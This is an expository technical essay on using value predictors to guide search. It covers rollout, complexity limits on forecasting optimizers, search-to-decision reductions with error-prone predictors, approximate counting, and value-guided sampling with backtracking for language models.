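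The remedy is to remember the best complete solution found, including the one that the base heuristic finds from the start, and return it at the end. The result is then never worse than the base heuristic's. But this requires the solution itself, which a predictor that reports only numbers doesn't provide. The visitor learns that the agent can collect 8 coins, but not how. She can notice the problem at the entrance, since both corridors have forecasts below 8, and let the agent take over there if it is available. One variant of the rollout algorithm does this, handing over to the base heuristic as soon as every next step has a worse forecast than the current one.

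Bertsekas and colleagues tested these methods on a repair shop that must divide its spare parts between machines that have broken down and machines that may break down later. They generated 5,000 random cases and found the optimal average cost, 33.69, by brute force. One base heuristic estimates what share of the parts to use now, with a parameter a that raises or lowers that share. The other ranks repairs by the value of the machine.

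| Base heuristic | Cost alone | With rollout | With rollout, keeping the best solution seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts, a = 0.5 | 49.00 | 43.09 | 43.06 |
| Share of parts, a = 1.0 | 37.23 | 37.76 | 35.83 |
| Share of parts, a = 1.5 | 41.28 | 36.11 | 34.93 |
| Value of machine | 38.75 | 35.97 | 35.94 |

In the second row, plain rollout does worse than the heuristic it builds on. The share heuristic isn't guaranteed to be consistent, because it recalculates the share whenever it restarts. Keeping the best solution prevents rollout from doing worse than the heuristic. The heuristic that does best on its own (a = 1.0) is also not the best one to build on. With a = 1.5, the heuristic is 7.59 above the optimum, and rollout removes 84% of that excess.

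### What a forecast costs

In all these experiments, the forecasts came from simulation, so each one took as much computation as a run of the optimizer. Choosing a single move takes one run for each move compared.

Bertsekas illustrates the benefit with a binary tree that has N levels and some blocked branches. The goal is to get from the root to a leaf. A greedy walker takes an open branch whenever there is one and never looks ahead. Rollout runs the greedy walker at most 2N times. On large random trees, rollout takes about N times as much computation as the greedy walker alone and is about N times as likely to succeed. For N = 20, it needs at most 40 short walks in a tree with about a million leaves.

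The theorem limits how much faster a forecast can be than simulation. If an agent makes 40 decisions with 30 options each, the visitor needs at most 1,200 forecasts to match its result. If a forecast took less than 1/1,200 of the time of a full run, she would match the agent in less time than the agent needs. So if no method gets equally good results faster than the agent, forecasts that are correct for every state must take, on average, at least about 1/1,200 of the time of a run. They could still be a thousand times faster than simulation.

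A predictor that must handle every program has almost no such room. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies, for example, that computers can answer some yes-or-no questions about inputs of length n in n³ steps but not in n² steps. Suppose a forecaster could take any program and any input, of total length n, and determine in n² steps whether the program will answer "yes" within n³ steps. Someone could then write a program that reads the text of any program, runs the forecaster to predict what that program will answer when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. When this new program reads its own text, it contradicts the forecast. Because the forecaster is fast, the new program also finishes within n³ steps for long enough texts, so the forecast is wrong.

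This result does not depend on P ≠ NP. It applies to forecasting the value an optimizer achieves as well as the solution it finds, because the forecaster fails even at predicting a single bit. Particular optimizers can still be easy to forecast, such as a chess program that thinks for an hour and then always resigns.

### Forecasting a given local search

Theorists have studied this question for local search, an optimizer that starts from some solution and keeps moving to a better neighbouring solution until it reaches a local optimum, where no neighbour is better. For tours, the neighbours might be all the tours that differ in two roads. Simulating such a search can take a very long time. According to *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025), searches that exchange up to k roads at a time can need exponentially many steps, for every k ≥ 2.

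Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, asked whether there is a shortcut to the local optimum that a given search will reach from a given start. They constructed a search for which a fast shortcut would imply P = NP. It runs over the assignments of a SAT formula, read as binary numbers s with 1 for true. It starts with all variables true, and the only neighbour of s is s − 1. The search minimises a score that is 0 if the assignment satisfies the formula and s otherwise, so it counts down until it finds a satisfying assignment. For the four-clause formula whose only solution is x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ true, it goes from 7 through 6, 5 and 4 to 3 and stops. If the formula has no solution, it counts down to 0. Anyone who can forecast the end point can therefore solve SAT by checking whether that assignment satisfies the formula.

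The value reached, however, is trivial to forecast in this example, because every run ends with a score of 0. It becomes hard to forecast if failing assignments have a score of s + 1, because the search then ends with 0 for a satisfiable formula and with 1 for an unsatisfiable one. So the value is not necessarily hard to forecast when the end point is, and one has to check each result separately.

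Johnson and colleagues extended their result to the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, a practical method for splitting a network into two equal halves with little connection between them. Finding the partition that this algorithm reaches from a given start is NP-hard. In their construction, the algorithm imitates another search, and the weight of the final partition is a constant plus a fixed multiple of that search's score, apart from a negligible term for breaking ties. If that search uses the changed score, the value that Kernighan–Lin reaches is therefore also NP-hard to forecast.

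Forecasting can be even harder, because a local search can simulate any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. In the simulation, each solution records the contents of the memory and a countdown clock, and its only neighbour records the memory one step later and the clock one lower. If the search minimizes a score equal to twice the clock reading, every step is an improvement. When the clock reaches zero, the memory contains the answer, so forecasting the end point is PSPACE-hard. If the score also adds 1 for a final "no", the final score shows the answer, so forecasting that score is PSPACE-hard too.

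That search is artificial, but Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1991 that the same hardness holds for natural ones. An example is a search for Max-Cut, which divides the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. The search moves one point at a time to the other group. Elsässer and Tscheuschner explain in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (2010) that Schäffer and Yannakakis used a stricter kind of reduction, which preserves both the exponentially long searches and the PSPACE-completeness of finding where they end. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues point out in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* that each such theorem applies to one rule for choosing among improving moves. The theorems also concern the local optimum itself, not its value.

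For Max-Cut, an exact value can still reveal where the search ends. Suppose the network has m links with whole-number weights, every move changes the total weight of the links between the groups, and the search always makes the first improving move in a fixed order. We can multiply every weight by 2ᵐ and then add 1, 2, 4 and so on to successive links, as the salesman did with his roads. The additions are too small to change whether a move is an improvement, so the search makes the same moves. The last m binary digits of the final total then show which links run between the groups. On such networks, forecasting exact values is therefore as hard as forecasting which links the search will cut.

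The hard cases are unusual. If every link has the same weight, each improvement raises the total by at least one link, so the search takes at most as many steps as there are links, and simulating it takes little compute. In networks where every point has exactly three links, the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of points, whatever the weights. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved that if no point has more than about log n links, where n is the number of points, a little random noise in the weights makes the search end in polynomial time with high probability. In the studies that Johnson and his co-authors reviewed, local searches always finished in reasonable time.

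A forecast has to cover the right states, however hard it is to compute. To choose a corridor, the visitor needs values for both, including the one the agent would never enter. A forecast for the starting state alone, "3 coins from the entrance", gives her no reason to prefer either corridor. The amateur's forecast that Deep Blue will beat her has the same limitation. To choose moves with it, she would need to know how Deep Blue would fare if it took over her side after each move she could make. With forecasts for several optimizers from the same start, she could choose which to employ, but she would still depend on that optimizer to find the moves.

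## When the predictor is wrong on some instances

The SAT procedure needs every answer to be right, because each answer determines the next formula it asks about. Take the four-clause formula again:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃).

Suppose a predictor makes a single mistake, answering "yes" when asked whether the formula has a satisfying assignment with x₁ true. The procedure keeps x₁ true, which leaves the contradictory clauses "x₃" and "not x₃". The correct answers to the next two questions are both "no", so the procedure sets the other two variables to false, which violates the second clause. No later answer could have repaired the mistake. The procedure also fails if the predictor gets x₁ right but wrongly answers "no" for x₂, because both variables in the first clause are then false.

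In a search with hundreds of questions, even rare errors add up. Repeating a question doesn't help if the predictor is deterministic, since the answer is always the same.

### Questions unlike the test instances

The predictor's accuracy on the original instances may also be a poor guide to its accuracy during the search, because every question after the first is about a restricted instance. Suppose someone tests a predictor on random 3SAT formulas in which every clause has exactly three literals. Setting half the variables to random values makes about 58% of the clauses true, and those clauses drop out. Only about 30% of the remaining clauses still have three literals, so the test set contained no formulas of this kind.

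Even a tiny share of errors can defeat a search if most of its queries fall where the predictor is wrong. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) shows this for a binary search that treats witnesses as binary numbers. The search looks for the smallest witness by querying whether an instance has a witness no larger than w, for successive values of w. Suppose witnesses have 100 bits, and the predictor fails only when w has the same first 20 bits as the smallest witness. A random w has those first 20 bits about once in a million times, but after about 20 queries, every w in the search has them. The search finds 20 bits of the witness and leaves 2⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10²⁴, for the rest.

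### Asking for each bit separately

Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989) found a way around this, which Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey explains. Suppose for now that each instance has at most one witness, and that witnesses have m bits. As in the parallel search for SAT, the procedure uses m questions, where the i-th is whether instance x has a witness whose i-th bit is 1. No question depends on an earlier answer, so a random instance x and a random position i give a random question of this kind. Accuracy on random questions therefore carries over to the search.

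If the predictor answers a fraction 1 − δ/m of these questions correctly, the procedure finds the witness, where there is one, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the instances. This is because each wrong answer affects only one instance. With m = 100 questions per instance, a million instances produce 100 million questions. An error rate of 0.01% then means 10,000 wrong answers, which can make the search fail on at most 10,000 instances, or 1%. An error rate of 1% means a million wrong answers, enough to make every search fail. Most searches still succeed if the errors cluster on a few instances, but the error rate alone doesn't show whether the errors cluster.

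Questions don't have to come up exactly as often in the procedure as in the tests. If each question comes up at most 50 times as often in the procedure, the error rate rises at most 50-fold. Average-case complexity theory allows reductions in which this factor grows polynomially with the length of the instance.

When an instance has several witnesses, the procedure first isolates one with a version of Valiant and Vazirani's method. It picks a random hash function, which turns each possible witness into a string of m random-looking bits. For each j from 1 to m, it considers only witnesses whose strings begin with j zeros and asks about every witness bit i.

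For m = 100, that makes 10,000 questions per hash function. An error rate of one in 10,000 could then mean a wrong answer in every attempt, and Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the argument is useful only if the predictor fails on less than a fraction 1/m² of the questions. Suppose it fails on one in a million. Then at most 1% of all pairs of an instance and a hash function get a wrong answer, so at most 8% of instances can have wrong answers for an eighth or more of their hash functions. If isolation works for a quarter of the hash functions, then on the other 92% of instances, at least an eighth of the hash functions lead to a witness if one exists. The procedure can check each candidate, so it needs only one success, and thirty random hash functions include a successful one about 98% of the time.

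The predictor must answer questions about hash functions and single bits, and testing it only on plain formulas gives no evidence of how well it answers them. The theorem is therefore about NP as a whole. If every problem in NP has a decision algorithm that is right on most uniformly random instances, then every search problem in NP has a randomized algorithm that finds witnesses on most such instances. The theorem does not show that a good predictor for one problem can be turned into a good search algorithm for the same problem.

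### Hidden solutions

For some problems, a search can ask the predictor questions about the problem itself and keep them all within the tested distributions. In a planted problem, someone hides a solution in a random instance, and the predictor's task is to tell such instances from purely random ones.

Kühnemann, Polak and Rosen (2025), in *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem*, work with lists of vectors made of zeros and ones. With two lists, the task is to pick one vector from each so that no position has a 1 in both. Suppose each entry is 1 with probability 20%. One could hide a solution by taking a random vector from each list and changing the second vector's 1 to a 0 wherever both have a 1, but the second vector would then have only 16% ones and would stand out. Their construction therefore also changes the second vector's 0 to a 1 with probability 1/16 wherever both vectors have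 a 0. Those positions make up 64% of the total, so this restores the missing 4%. Each planted vector on its own then has exactly the same distribution as every other vector in the lists, and the two differ from the rest only in how they relate to each other.

Replacing a planted vector with a new random one gives an ordinary random instance, while replacing only other vectors gives an ordinary planted instance. To find the planted vector in a list of 1,000, someone can replace half of the list and ask the predictor whether the instance still contains a planted solution. If the answer is "yes", the vector is in the half she kept. By repeatedly halving the remaining candidates, she locates the vector in ten questions, and ten more locate its partner in the second list. If the predictor errs 1% of the time on each of the two kinds of instance, she finds the pair at least 80% of the time, whether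 or not the errors are independent. For k lists of n vectors, the chance of failure is at most k⌈log₂ n⌉ times the predictor's error rate, so with a fixed error rate the guarantee eventually disappears as the lists grow.

A method based on counting avoids this. Kühnemann and colleagues adapted it from *k-SUM in the Sparse Regime* (Agrawal, Saha and colleagues, 2023), which is about finding k numbers in a list whose sum is zero modulo some M. For two lists of vectors, each round replaces every vector with probability 29%, so both planted vectors survive in half of the rounds. The method counts, for each vector, the rounds in which it survived and the predictor answered "yes". With a perfect predictor, a planted vector scores in 50% of rounds and any other vector in about 35%. If the predictor errs in up to 3.7% of the rounds, the gap narrows to 46% against 39% at worst, and a number of rounds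 proportional to log n still suffices to distinguish them. The tolerable error rate does not depend on n. The predictor may do much worse on particular instances, but only on a few of them if its overall error rate is low.

### Predictors barely better than chance

Some searches can use a much weaker predictor if they have a lot of data. In *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, Tan and Vasudevan (2026) consider a secret string of n bits. A fixed rule, such as "take the majority", computes each output bit from a few randomly chosen secret bits. The search problem is to find a string that produces the outputs, given the positions of the bits used for each one. The decision problem is to tell these outputs from random bits. A predictor's advantage, ε, is how much more often it answers "real" for real outputs than for random bits. If it answers "real" 51% of the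 time for real outputs and 50% of the time for random bits, its advantage is 1%.

The reduction tests whether the first secret bit equals the i-th by changing the list of positions. Wherever position 1 or position i appears, the reduction replaces it with one of the two, chosen at random. The altered list is still uniformly random. If the two bits are equal, the outputs fit the new list as well as the old one. If they differ, some outputs no longer fit, and the data look slightly more like random bits.

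A single change of this kind may have no visible effect on the predictor's answers. But after roughly n log(n/ε) changes to random pairs of positions, the list is almost unrelated to the outputs, and the share of "real" answers has dropped by about ε. So on average each change that matters lowers that share by about ε divided by the number of changes. The reduction therefore makes a random number of changes first, then the one for positions 1 and i, and measures how often the answer is "real". Repeating this with new outputs from the same secret determines which bits equal the first, which leaves two candidates for the secret.

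Such a small difference takes many repetitions to detect. If the predictor needs m outputs, the search needs about m(n/ε)², up to logarithmic factors. For a secret of 1,000 bits and an advantage of 1%, that is 10¹⁰ times as many. The search succeeds with a probability proportional to ε, because the whole advantage may come from a small share of secrets. A predictor that returns "real" only for outputs from 1% of the secrets has an advantage of 1% but doesn't help find the other 99%.

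Earlier reductions required a rule with at least one input that changes the output whenever it changes. Majority of three has no such input, since one bit makes no difference when the other two agree. It also shows that some increase in the number of outputs is unavoidable. Two outputs that share a secret bit tend to agree, and about √n outputs are likely to include such a pair, which is enough for a small advantage in recognising that a solution exists. Finding the secret takes far more outputs, because √n output bits cannot determine n secret bits. Tan and Vasudevan calculate that their reduction uses about n^1.5 times as many outputs as the best conceivable one.

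All of this requires new outputs from the same secret. Nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary SAT formula into typical random formulas whose answers would reveal whether the original is satisfiable. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, under standard assumptions, a reduction that fixes all its questions in advance and works with every predictor cannot turn accuracy on most random instances into accuracy on all instances of an NP-complete problem.

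### Testing answers and finding errors

Someone who doubts a "yes" can test it by trying to extract a witness. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) describes how to adapt the SAT procedure for this by asking about both values of the next variable at each step. If the predictor answers "yes" for a formula and "no" for both restrictions, at least one of the three answers is wrong. In the example at the start of this section, the wrong "yes" for x₁ true is exposed at the next step, when the answers for x₂ true and x₂ false are both "no". If no contradiction appears, the search reaches a complete assignment, which either satisfies the formula or shows that the last "yes" was wrong. For 300 variables, this takes at most 601 questions.

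A "no" cannot be checked this way, because a predictor that wrongly answers "no" for a satisfiable formula may also answer "no" for all its restrictions, which is consistent with the first answer. Some algorithms answer "don't know" where they would otherwise err, so their "no" is reliable, but checking that an algorithm has this property is difficult for the same reason.

It is nevertheless possible to find a predictor's errors by running the search on a formula about the predictor itself. Gutfreund and colleagues proved that, given the program of any polynomial-time algorithm that fails to solve SAT, one can efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong. This works for infinitely many input lengths n. The idea is to consider the statement:

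"There is a satisfiable formula of length n for which the search guided by this algorithm does not find a satisfying assignment."

The statement is in NP because a witness consists of such a formula and a satisfying assignment, which we can check by running the search. If the statement were only that the algorithm errs on some formula, it would not obviously be in NP, because the error could be a false "yes", and proving that would mean proving a formula unsatisfiable.

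Since the statement is in NP, one can translate it into a SAT formula F. If the search fails on some satisfiable formula of length n, F is satisfiable. Now run the search on F, using the algorithm's own answers:

- If the answers contradict one another, the search has found up to three formulas, one of which the algorithm gets wrong.
- If the algorithm answers "no" for F, that is an error, because F is satisfiable.
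- If the search succeeds, the witness it finds contains a satisfiable formula G on which the search fails. Running it on G then produces either a contradiction or a wrong "no" for G.

The construction requires the algorithm's program, because F describes the algorithm's computation step by step. This makes F extremely long for any realistic predictor, so the proof is not a practical way to test one. *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) reports a version by Atserias that needs only query access to the algorithm. This version works with probability at least 1/8, assuming that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT with a small chance of error.

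A set of three formulas does not show which answer is wrong. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) gives an efficient method for finding individual formulas for which the algorithm wrongly answers "no". Each comes with a satisfying assignment that proves the error, even though nobody can test an arbitrary "no". The method again works for infinitely many lengths, assuming that SAT has no efficient randomized algorithm.

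If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time predictor for SAT is highly accurate on every source of instances that a polynomial-time program can generate. For a deterministic predictor, choosing at random among the formulas produced by the method for finding its errors gives an error rate of at least 1/6 at infinitely many lengths. *Improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (Vereshchagin, 2011) raised the guaranteed error rate for randomized algorithms to nearly 1/3. The source of hard instances depends on the predictor, however, so the theorem doesn't rule out a different good predictor for each source. Training a predictor on the formulas it got wrong would produce another polynomial-time program, and the same method would find errors in that one too.

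## When the predictor gives approximate values

An inexact forecast can hide the difference that a search relies on, as it did when a landslide closed one of the salesman's roads. It can even make the wrong choice look better. Suppose some assignment satisfies all 1,000 clauses of a formula, but at most 998 can be satisfied if x₁ is false. A predictor with errors of up to 1% can be off by ten clauses, so it may report 995 for "true" and 1,000 for "false".

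Much smaller errors can ruin a search too. Take a formula made of 250 groups of four clauses, where each group has its own variables x, y and z:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (x or z) and (x or not z).

If x is true, all four clauses hold. If x is false, exactly two hold, whatever y and z are. A predictor could give a value one clause too low when the most recently fixed x is true and one too high when it is false. For the first x, the best scores are 1,000 and 998, so both forecasts are 999. If the search breaks ties by choosing "false", it loses two clauses. The next two forecasts are both 997, so the search again chooses "false". After 250 such choices, it has satisfied only 500 of the 1,000 clauses, although no forecast was off by more than one. Each loss shows up in the forecasts only one step later, after the search has fixed that x.

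### The loss from acting on approximate values

No predictor of this accuracy can cause a larger loss. If every forecast is within ε of the optimal value, a search that always takes the option with the best forecast loses at most 2ε per choice, because the forecast for the best option can be ε too low and the forecast for another option ε too high. Over n choices, the search loses at most 2nε, which here is 2 × 250 × 1 = 500 clauses.

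Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a similar bound for tasks that never end. In such tasks, a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward after t steps counts γᵗ times its size. Suppose an agent has a forecast within ε of the optimal value for every state and always takes the action that looks best. It then falls short of the optimum by at most

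2γε/(1 − γ).

To prove this, let L be the agent's loss in the state where that loss is largest. The action that looks best there is worse than the best action by at most 2γε, because the forecasts are for the next state and so are discounted by γ. The agent loses at most L in the next state, and that loss is also discounted by γ. So L is at most 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no policy can collect a discounted total of more than 100. With forecast errors of up to 0.1, the agent loses at most 19.8. With errors of up to 1, which is 1% of the range of possible totals, the bound is 198. This guarantees nothing, because the agent can't lose more than 100. Mastin and Jaillet mention similar bounds for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

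Computing ε requires knowing the optimal values, but one can bound it without them. For each state, one can compare the forecast with the highest value that any action gives for the reward plus the discounted forecast for the next state. If the two never differ by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees ε ≤ 0.1 only if δ is at most 0.001.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss may not mean the agent is close to succeeding. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the quickest route takes 20 steps, and γ is 0.5. The optimal value is then about one millionth, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only about one millionth.

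### Counting solutions and drawing them at random

A predictor might instead estimate how many solutions an instance has. If its estimates are always within a factor of ten, it reports zero exactly when there are no solutions, because only zero is within a factor of ten of zero. A search that avoids options with an estimate of zero therefore never reaches a dead end. Even a very rough count of satisfying assignments is NP-hard to compute, since it reveals whether a formula is satisfiable. But if a formula is an "or" of several "ands", finding one solution is trivial, and a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can closely estimate the number of solutions.

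Counts also make it possible to draw a solution at random, with every solution equally likely. The formula (x or y) has three solutions, two with x true and one with x false, so an algorithm can set x to true with probability 2/3. If x is true, y can take either value, and the algorithm sets it to true with probability 1/2. If x is false, y must be true. Each solution therefore has probability 1/3.

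Conversely, one can estimate the number of solutions by sampling them at random. In a large sample of solutions to (x or y), about 2/3 have x true. In a second sample, drawn only from those with x true, about half have y true. Fixing both leaves one solution, so the total is about 1 ÷ (2/3 × 1/2) = 3. With n variables, the estimate is 1 divided by a product of n fractions. Fixing each variable to its more common value keeps every fraction near 1/2 or above, so a polynomial number of samples is enough to estimate them all accurately.

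Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that, for self-reducible problems, an efficient algorithm for approximating the number of solutions as closely as desired exists if and only if one exists for drawing solutions almost uniformly (as stated in *To CoT or To Loop?*, 2025). Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank showed in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (1998) that a randomized polynomial-time procedure with a yes-or-no oracle for NP can draw witnesses exactly uniformly. Such an oracle is therefore also enough for approximate counting, so approximately counting satisfying assignments is not much harder than deciding whether any exist.

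However, the sampling procedure above needs accurate counts. If each count is within a factor of 1 + ε, the probability of each choice can be off by a factor of (1 + ε)², and the probability of a solution with n variables by (1 + ε)²ⁿ. With 100 variables and errors of 1%, some solutions may come up seven times too often. If the counts are off by a factor of two, the probabilities may be off by a factor of 10⁶⁰.

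### A random walk that can undo its choices

Alistair Sinclair and Jerrum found a way to avoid this in 1989. They arrange the partial assignments in a tree, with the empty assignment at the root and the complete assignments at the leaves. Each link's weight is the estimated number of solutions below it. The weight is exact for links to complete assignments, because anyone can check whether a complete assignment is a solution. At each step, a random walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves up or down one of the links at its current position, chosen with probability proportional to the link's weight.

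Suppose the predictor estimates that (x or y) has 4 solutions with x false, when it has only 1. Someone who only moves down the tree sets x to false with probability 4/6, so she draws the solution with x false two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth. The random walk also goes to "x false" too often, but from there the link back up has weight 4 and the link to the solution has weight 1, so the walk returns to the root in four of five moves.

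In the long run, the walk spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of the links there. In this example, the totals are 6 for the root, 4 for "x true", 5 for "x false" and 1 for each solution. The walk is therefore equally likely to be at each of the three solutions, despite the wrong estimate. The error only makes sampling slower, because the walk is at a solution 1/6 of the time instead of 1/4 with correct counts.

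With correct counts, the weight of the link up equals the total weight of the links down, so the walk is equally likely to go either way and needs roughly n² steps to spread over n levels. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) notes that without these weights, a random walk on a tree can take time exponential in the tree's height. In a binary tree with equal weights, two links lead down and only one leads up, so a walk that enters the wrong branch rarely leaves it.

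Estimates may be off by any polynomial factor and the walk will still take only polynomial time. *Approximating #BIS in $\exp(\widetilde O(n^{1/3}))$ Time* (2026) uses the walk with an error factor that grows faster than any polynomial, which increases the running time accordingly. The problem is to count the sets of points with no links between them in a network whose points form two groups, with links only between the groups.

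### Language models guided by a process verifier

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A process verifier is a second model that scores partial answers. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal score is the probability that the language model would complete the partial answer correctly on its own. This score is the value function of a limited optimizer. It is also a kind of count, because if the model chose every token uniformly at random, the score would be the share of all completions that are correct.

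The aim is to sample answers from the model's distribution, conditioned on the answer being correct. Generating complete answers and discarding the wrong ones can take a huge number of attempts. For example, if the model picks 50 letters at random from a, b and c, and an answer is correct when it contains no c, only about one answer in 640 million is correct. Plain guided decoding instead multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by the value of the resulting partial answer, and draws a token in proportion to these products. With exact values, it produces a correct answer in 50 steps.

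Always taking the token with the highest value can work much worse than guided decoding, even if the values are exact. Suppose the model picks 20 bits at random. The reward is 1 if the first bit and the last ten are all 0, 1/512 if the first bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1/1,024 after a first bit of 0 and 1/512 after a first bit of 1, so a greedy search starts with 1 and gets 1/512. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial answers, does no better even if it keeps 512 of them. Guided decoding starts with 0 a third of the time, and whenever it does, it gets a reward of 1. The greedy search still beats the model's average of about 1/683, as the policy improvement theorem guarantees.

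Rohatgi and his co-authors show with two examples how small errors in the values can spoil guided decoding. In the first, the verifier scores partial answers in the three-letter task correctly, except that its score is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the last letter is a. If ε is 10%, guided decoding picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Answers of 400 letters then contain about 210 a's on average instead of 200, with a standard deviation of about 10. Answers of 10,000 letters contain about 5,238 instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the distributions with and without the error hardly overlap. The average excess of a's grows in proportion to the length H, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to √H, so the distance between the distributions is of order ε√H until it nears its maximum. Every answer is still correct, because the verifier gives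 a score of zero to any partial answer that contains a c.

In the second example, the model picks bits at random, and the reward favours ones so that 73% of the bits should be 1. The verifier is one step late, giving each partial answer the correct value of that answer without its last bit. Its scores are never off by more than a factor of two, but it always scores 0 and 1 equally as choices for the next bit, so guided decoding picks each half the time. The predictor for the 1,000-clause formula failed in the same way. But once another bit is added, the new score shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, and a procedure that can delete bits can use this information.

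Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), is a generalization of the Sinclair–Jerrum walk:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to the model's probability for it times the verifier's score for the extended answer. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the score of the current answer.
3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, add or delete a token with probability proportional to these weights.
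4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Return the answer if it is complete, and start again if it is not.

With the late verifier, a move deletes the last bit about 41% of the time if that bit is 1 and 65% of the time if it is 0. Ones are therefore kept more often, although the verifier doesn't help choose them.

If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the scores of complete answers are exact, about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the distribution of complete answers as close to the desired one as required. A run may not end on a complete answer, and getting one may take a number of runs proportional to H, or about H³ steps in total. Making the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces the total to about H². For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is about a million steps, compared with 1,000 for guided decoding. Scores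 off by a factor of two multiply the bound by 16, but the permitted error does not shrink as answers get longer.

Guided decoding is sufficient if the verifier's scores are consistent, meaning that the score of each partial answer is the average of the scores after the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. The scores are then the exact values for a slightly different reward, and guided decoding samples correctly for that reward, so errors do not build up with length. The scores in the three-letter example are inconsistent because an a raises the score of the current answer by 10%, but the possible continuations have the same scores as after a b. Some verifiers are consistent by construction because they derive their scores from a language model's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such verifiers seem to guide decoding better than those trained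 to output a score directly.

### How much backtracking helps in practice

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk as soon as it completed an answer. One task was to complete a string of 32 brackets so that they all matched. They trained a small language model on strings with 80% square brackets, then gave it an unusual beginning of 16 round brackets, which it rarely completes correctly. They guided each method with a verifier trained on 10,000 of the model's attempts and generated 3,000 completions with each.

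| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guided decoding | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Choosing the best of eight candidates is the most accurate method here but produces little variety. VGB is almost as accurate and produces many more distinct completions. The last row uses a technique from *Liftings of tree-structured Markov chains (extended abstract)* (Hayes and Sinclair, 2010) that makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.

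But anyone can check whether brackets match, and repeating guided decoding until it succeeds takes only about 29 steps per correct completion. VGB is worth the extra steps only if nobody can check the final answer or if the distribution of answers matters. A second experiment tested the distribution, using twelve unusual beginnings and an exact check of the final answer. VGB placed the opening brackets more accurately than guided decoding for all twelve, and took 315 to 508 steps per completion. Running the language model alone until it succeeded took 276 to 981 steps and gave exactly the right distribution. VGB took fewer steps than this for ten of the twelve beginnings, at best about 44% as many. The reduction should be greater for long answers that the model almost never gets right.

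In another task, training produces a late verifier. The model writes blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block is 1 if the number of ones before it is odd. An answer is correct if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit determines whether a block will end in 0, but to score that bit a verifier must compute whether the number of ones is even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. The next bit shows the result directly. For much of training, guided decoding therefore has to guess once per block, and its chance of getting ten blocks right is about one in 1,000. VGB goes back when a block ends in 1, and after the earliest stages of training it found correct answers faster, with a larger advantage for longer answers.

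A language model that has to avoid the letter "e" has a similar problem. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, avoided it in only 6 of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. The usual remedy is to block every token that contains an "e", but this can leave the model in the middle of a word that needs one, and in one example it wrote "hamburgars". VGB used a simple formula instead of a trained verifier. With one setting, VGB deletes a token a third of the time when every likely next token is allowed, but 91% of the time when the allowed tokens have a combined probability of only 5%. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the resulting passages more coherent than those from blocking alone.

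VGB does not always help. In a task of writing test cases for Python code, it reproduced the distribution of test-case lengths better than guided decoding, but the two methods showed no clear difference in the types of data or the number of different test cases. VGB's advantage in accuracy on this task disappeared when the verifier was given only the language model's internal representation of the last token, instead of an average over all the tokens written so far.

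### Errors that backtracking cannot repair

Backtracking can correct a score that is too high if later scores reveal the problem, as they do in the task with blocks of bits. But if a partial answer that could still succeed gets a score of zero, the walk never visits it, just as with a wrong "no" from a SAT predictor.

The guarantee for VGB limits the ratio between score and true value because limiting the difference would not be enough. Suppose only one answer of 100 bits is correct, and a verifier gives a score of zero to every partial answer of up to 50 bits and the exact value after that. Its scores are never off by more than 10⁻¹⁵, because the true values of short partial answers are so small. But nothing guides the choice of the first 50 bits, so any algorithm needs on the order of 10¹⁵ queries to find the answer.

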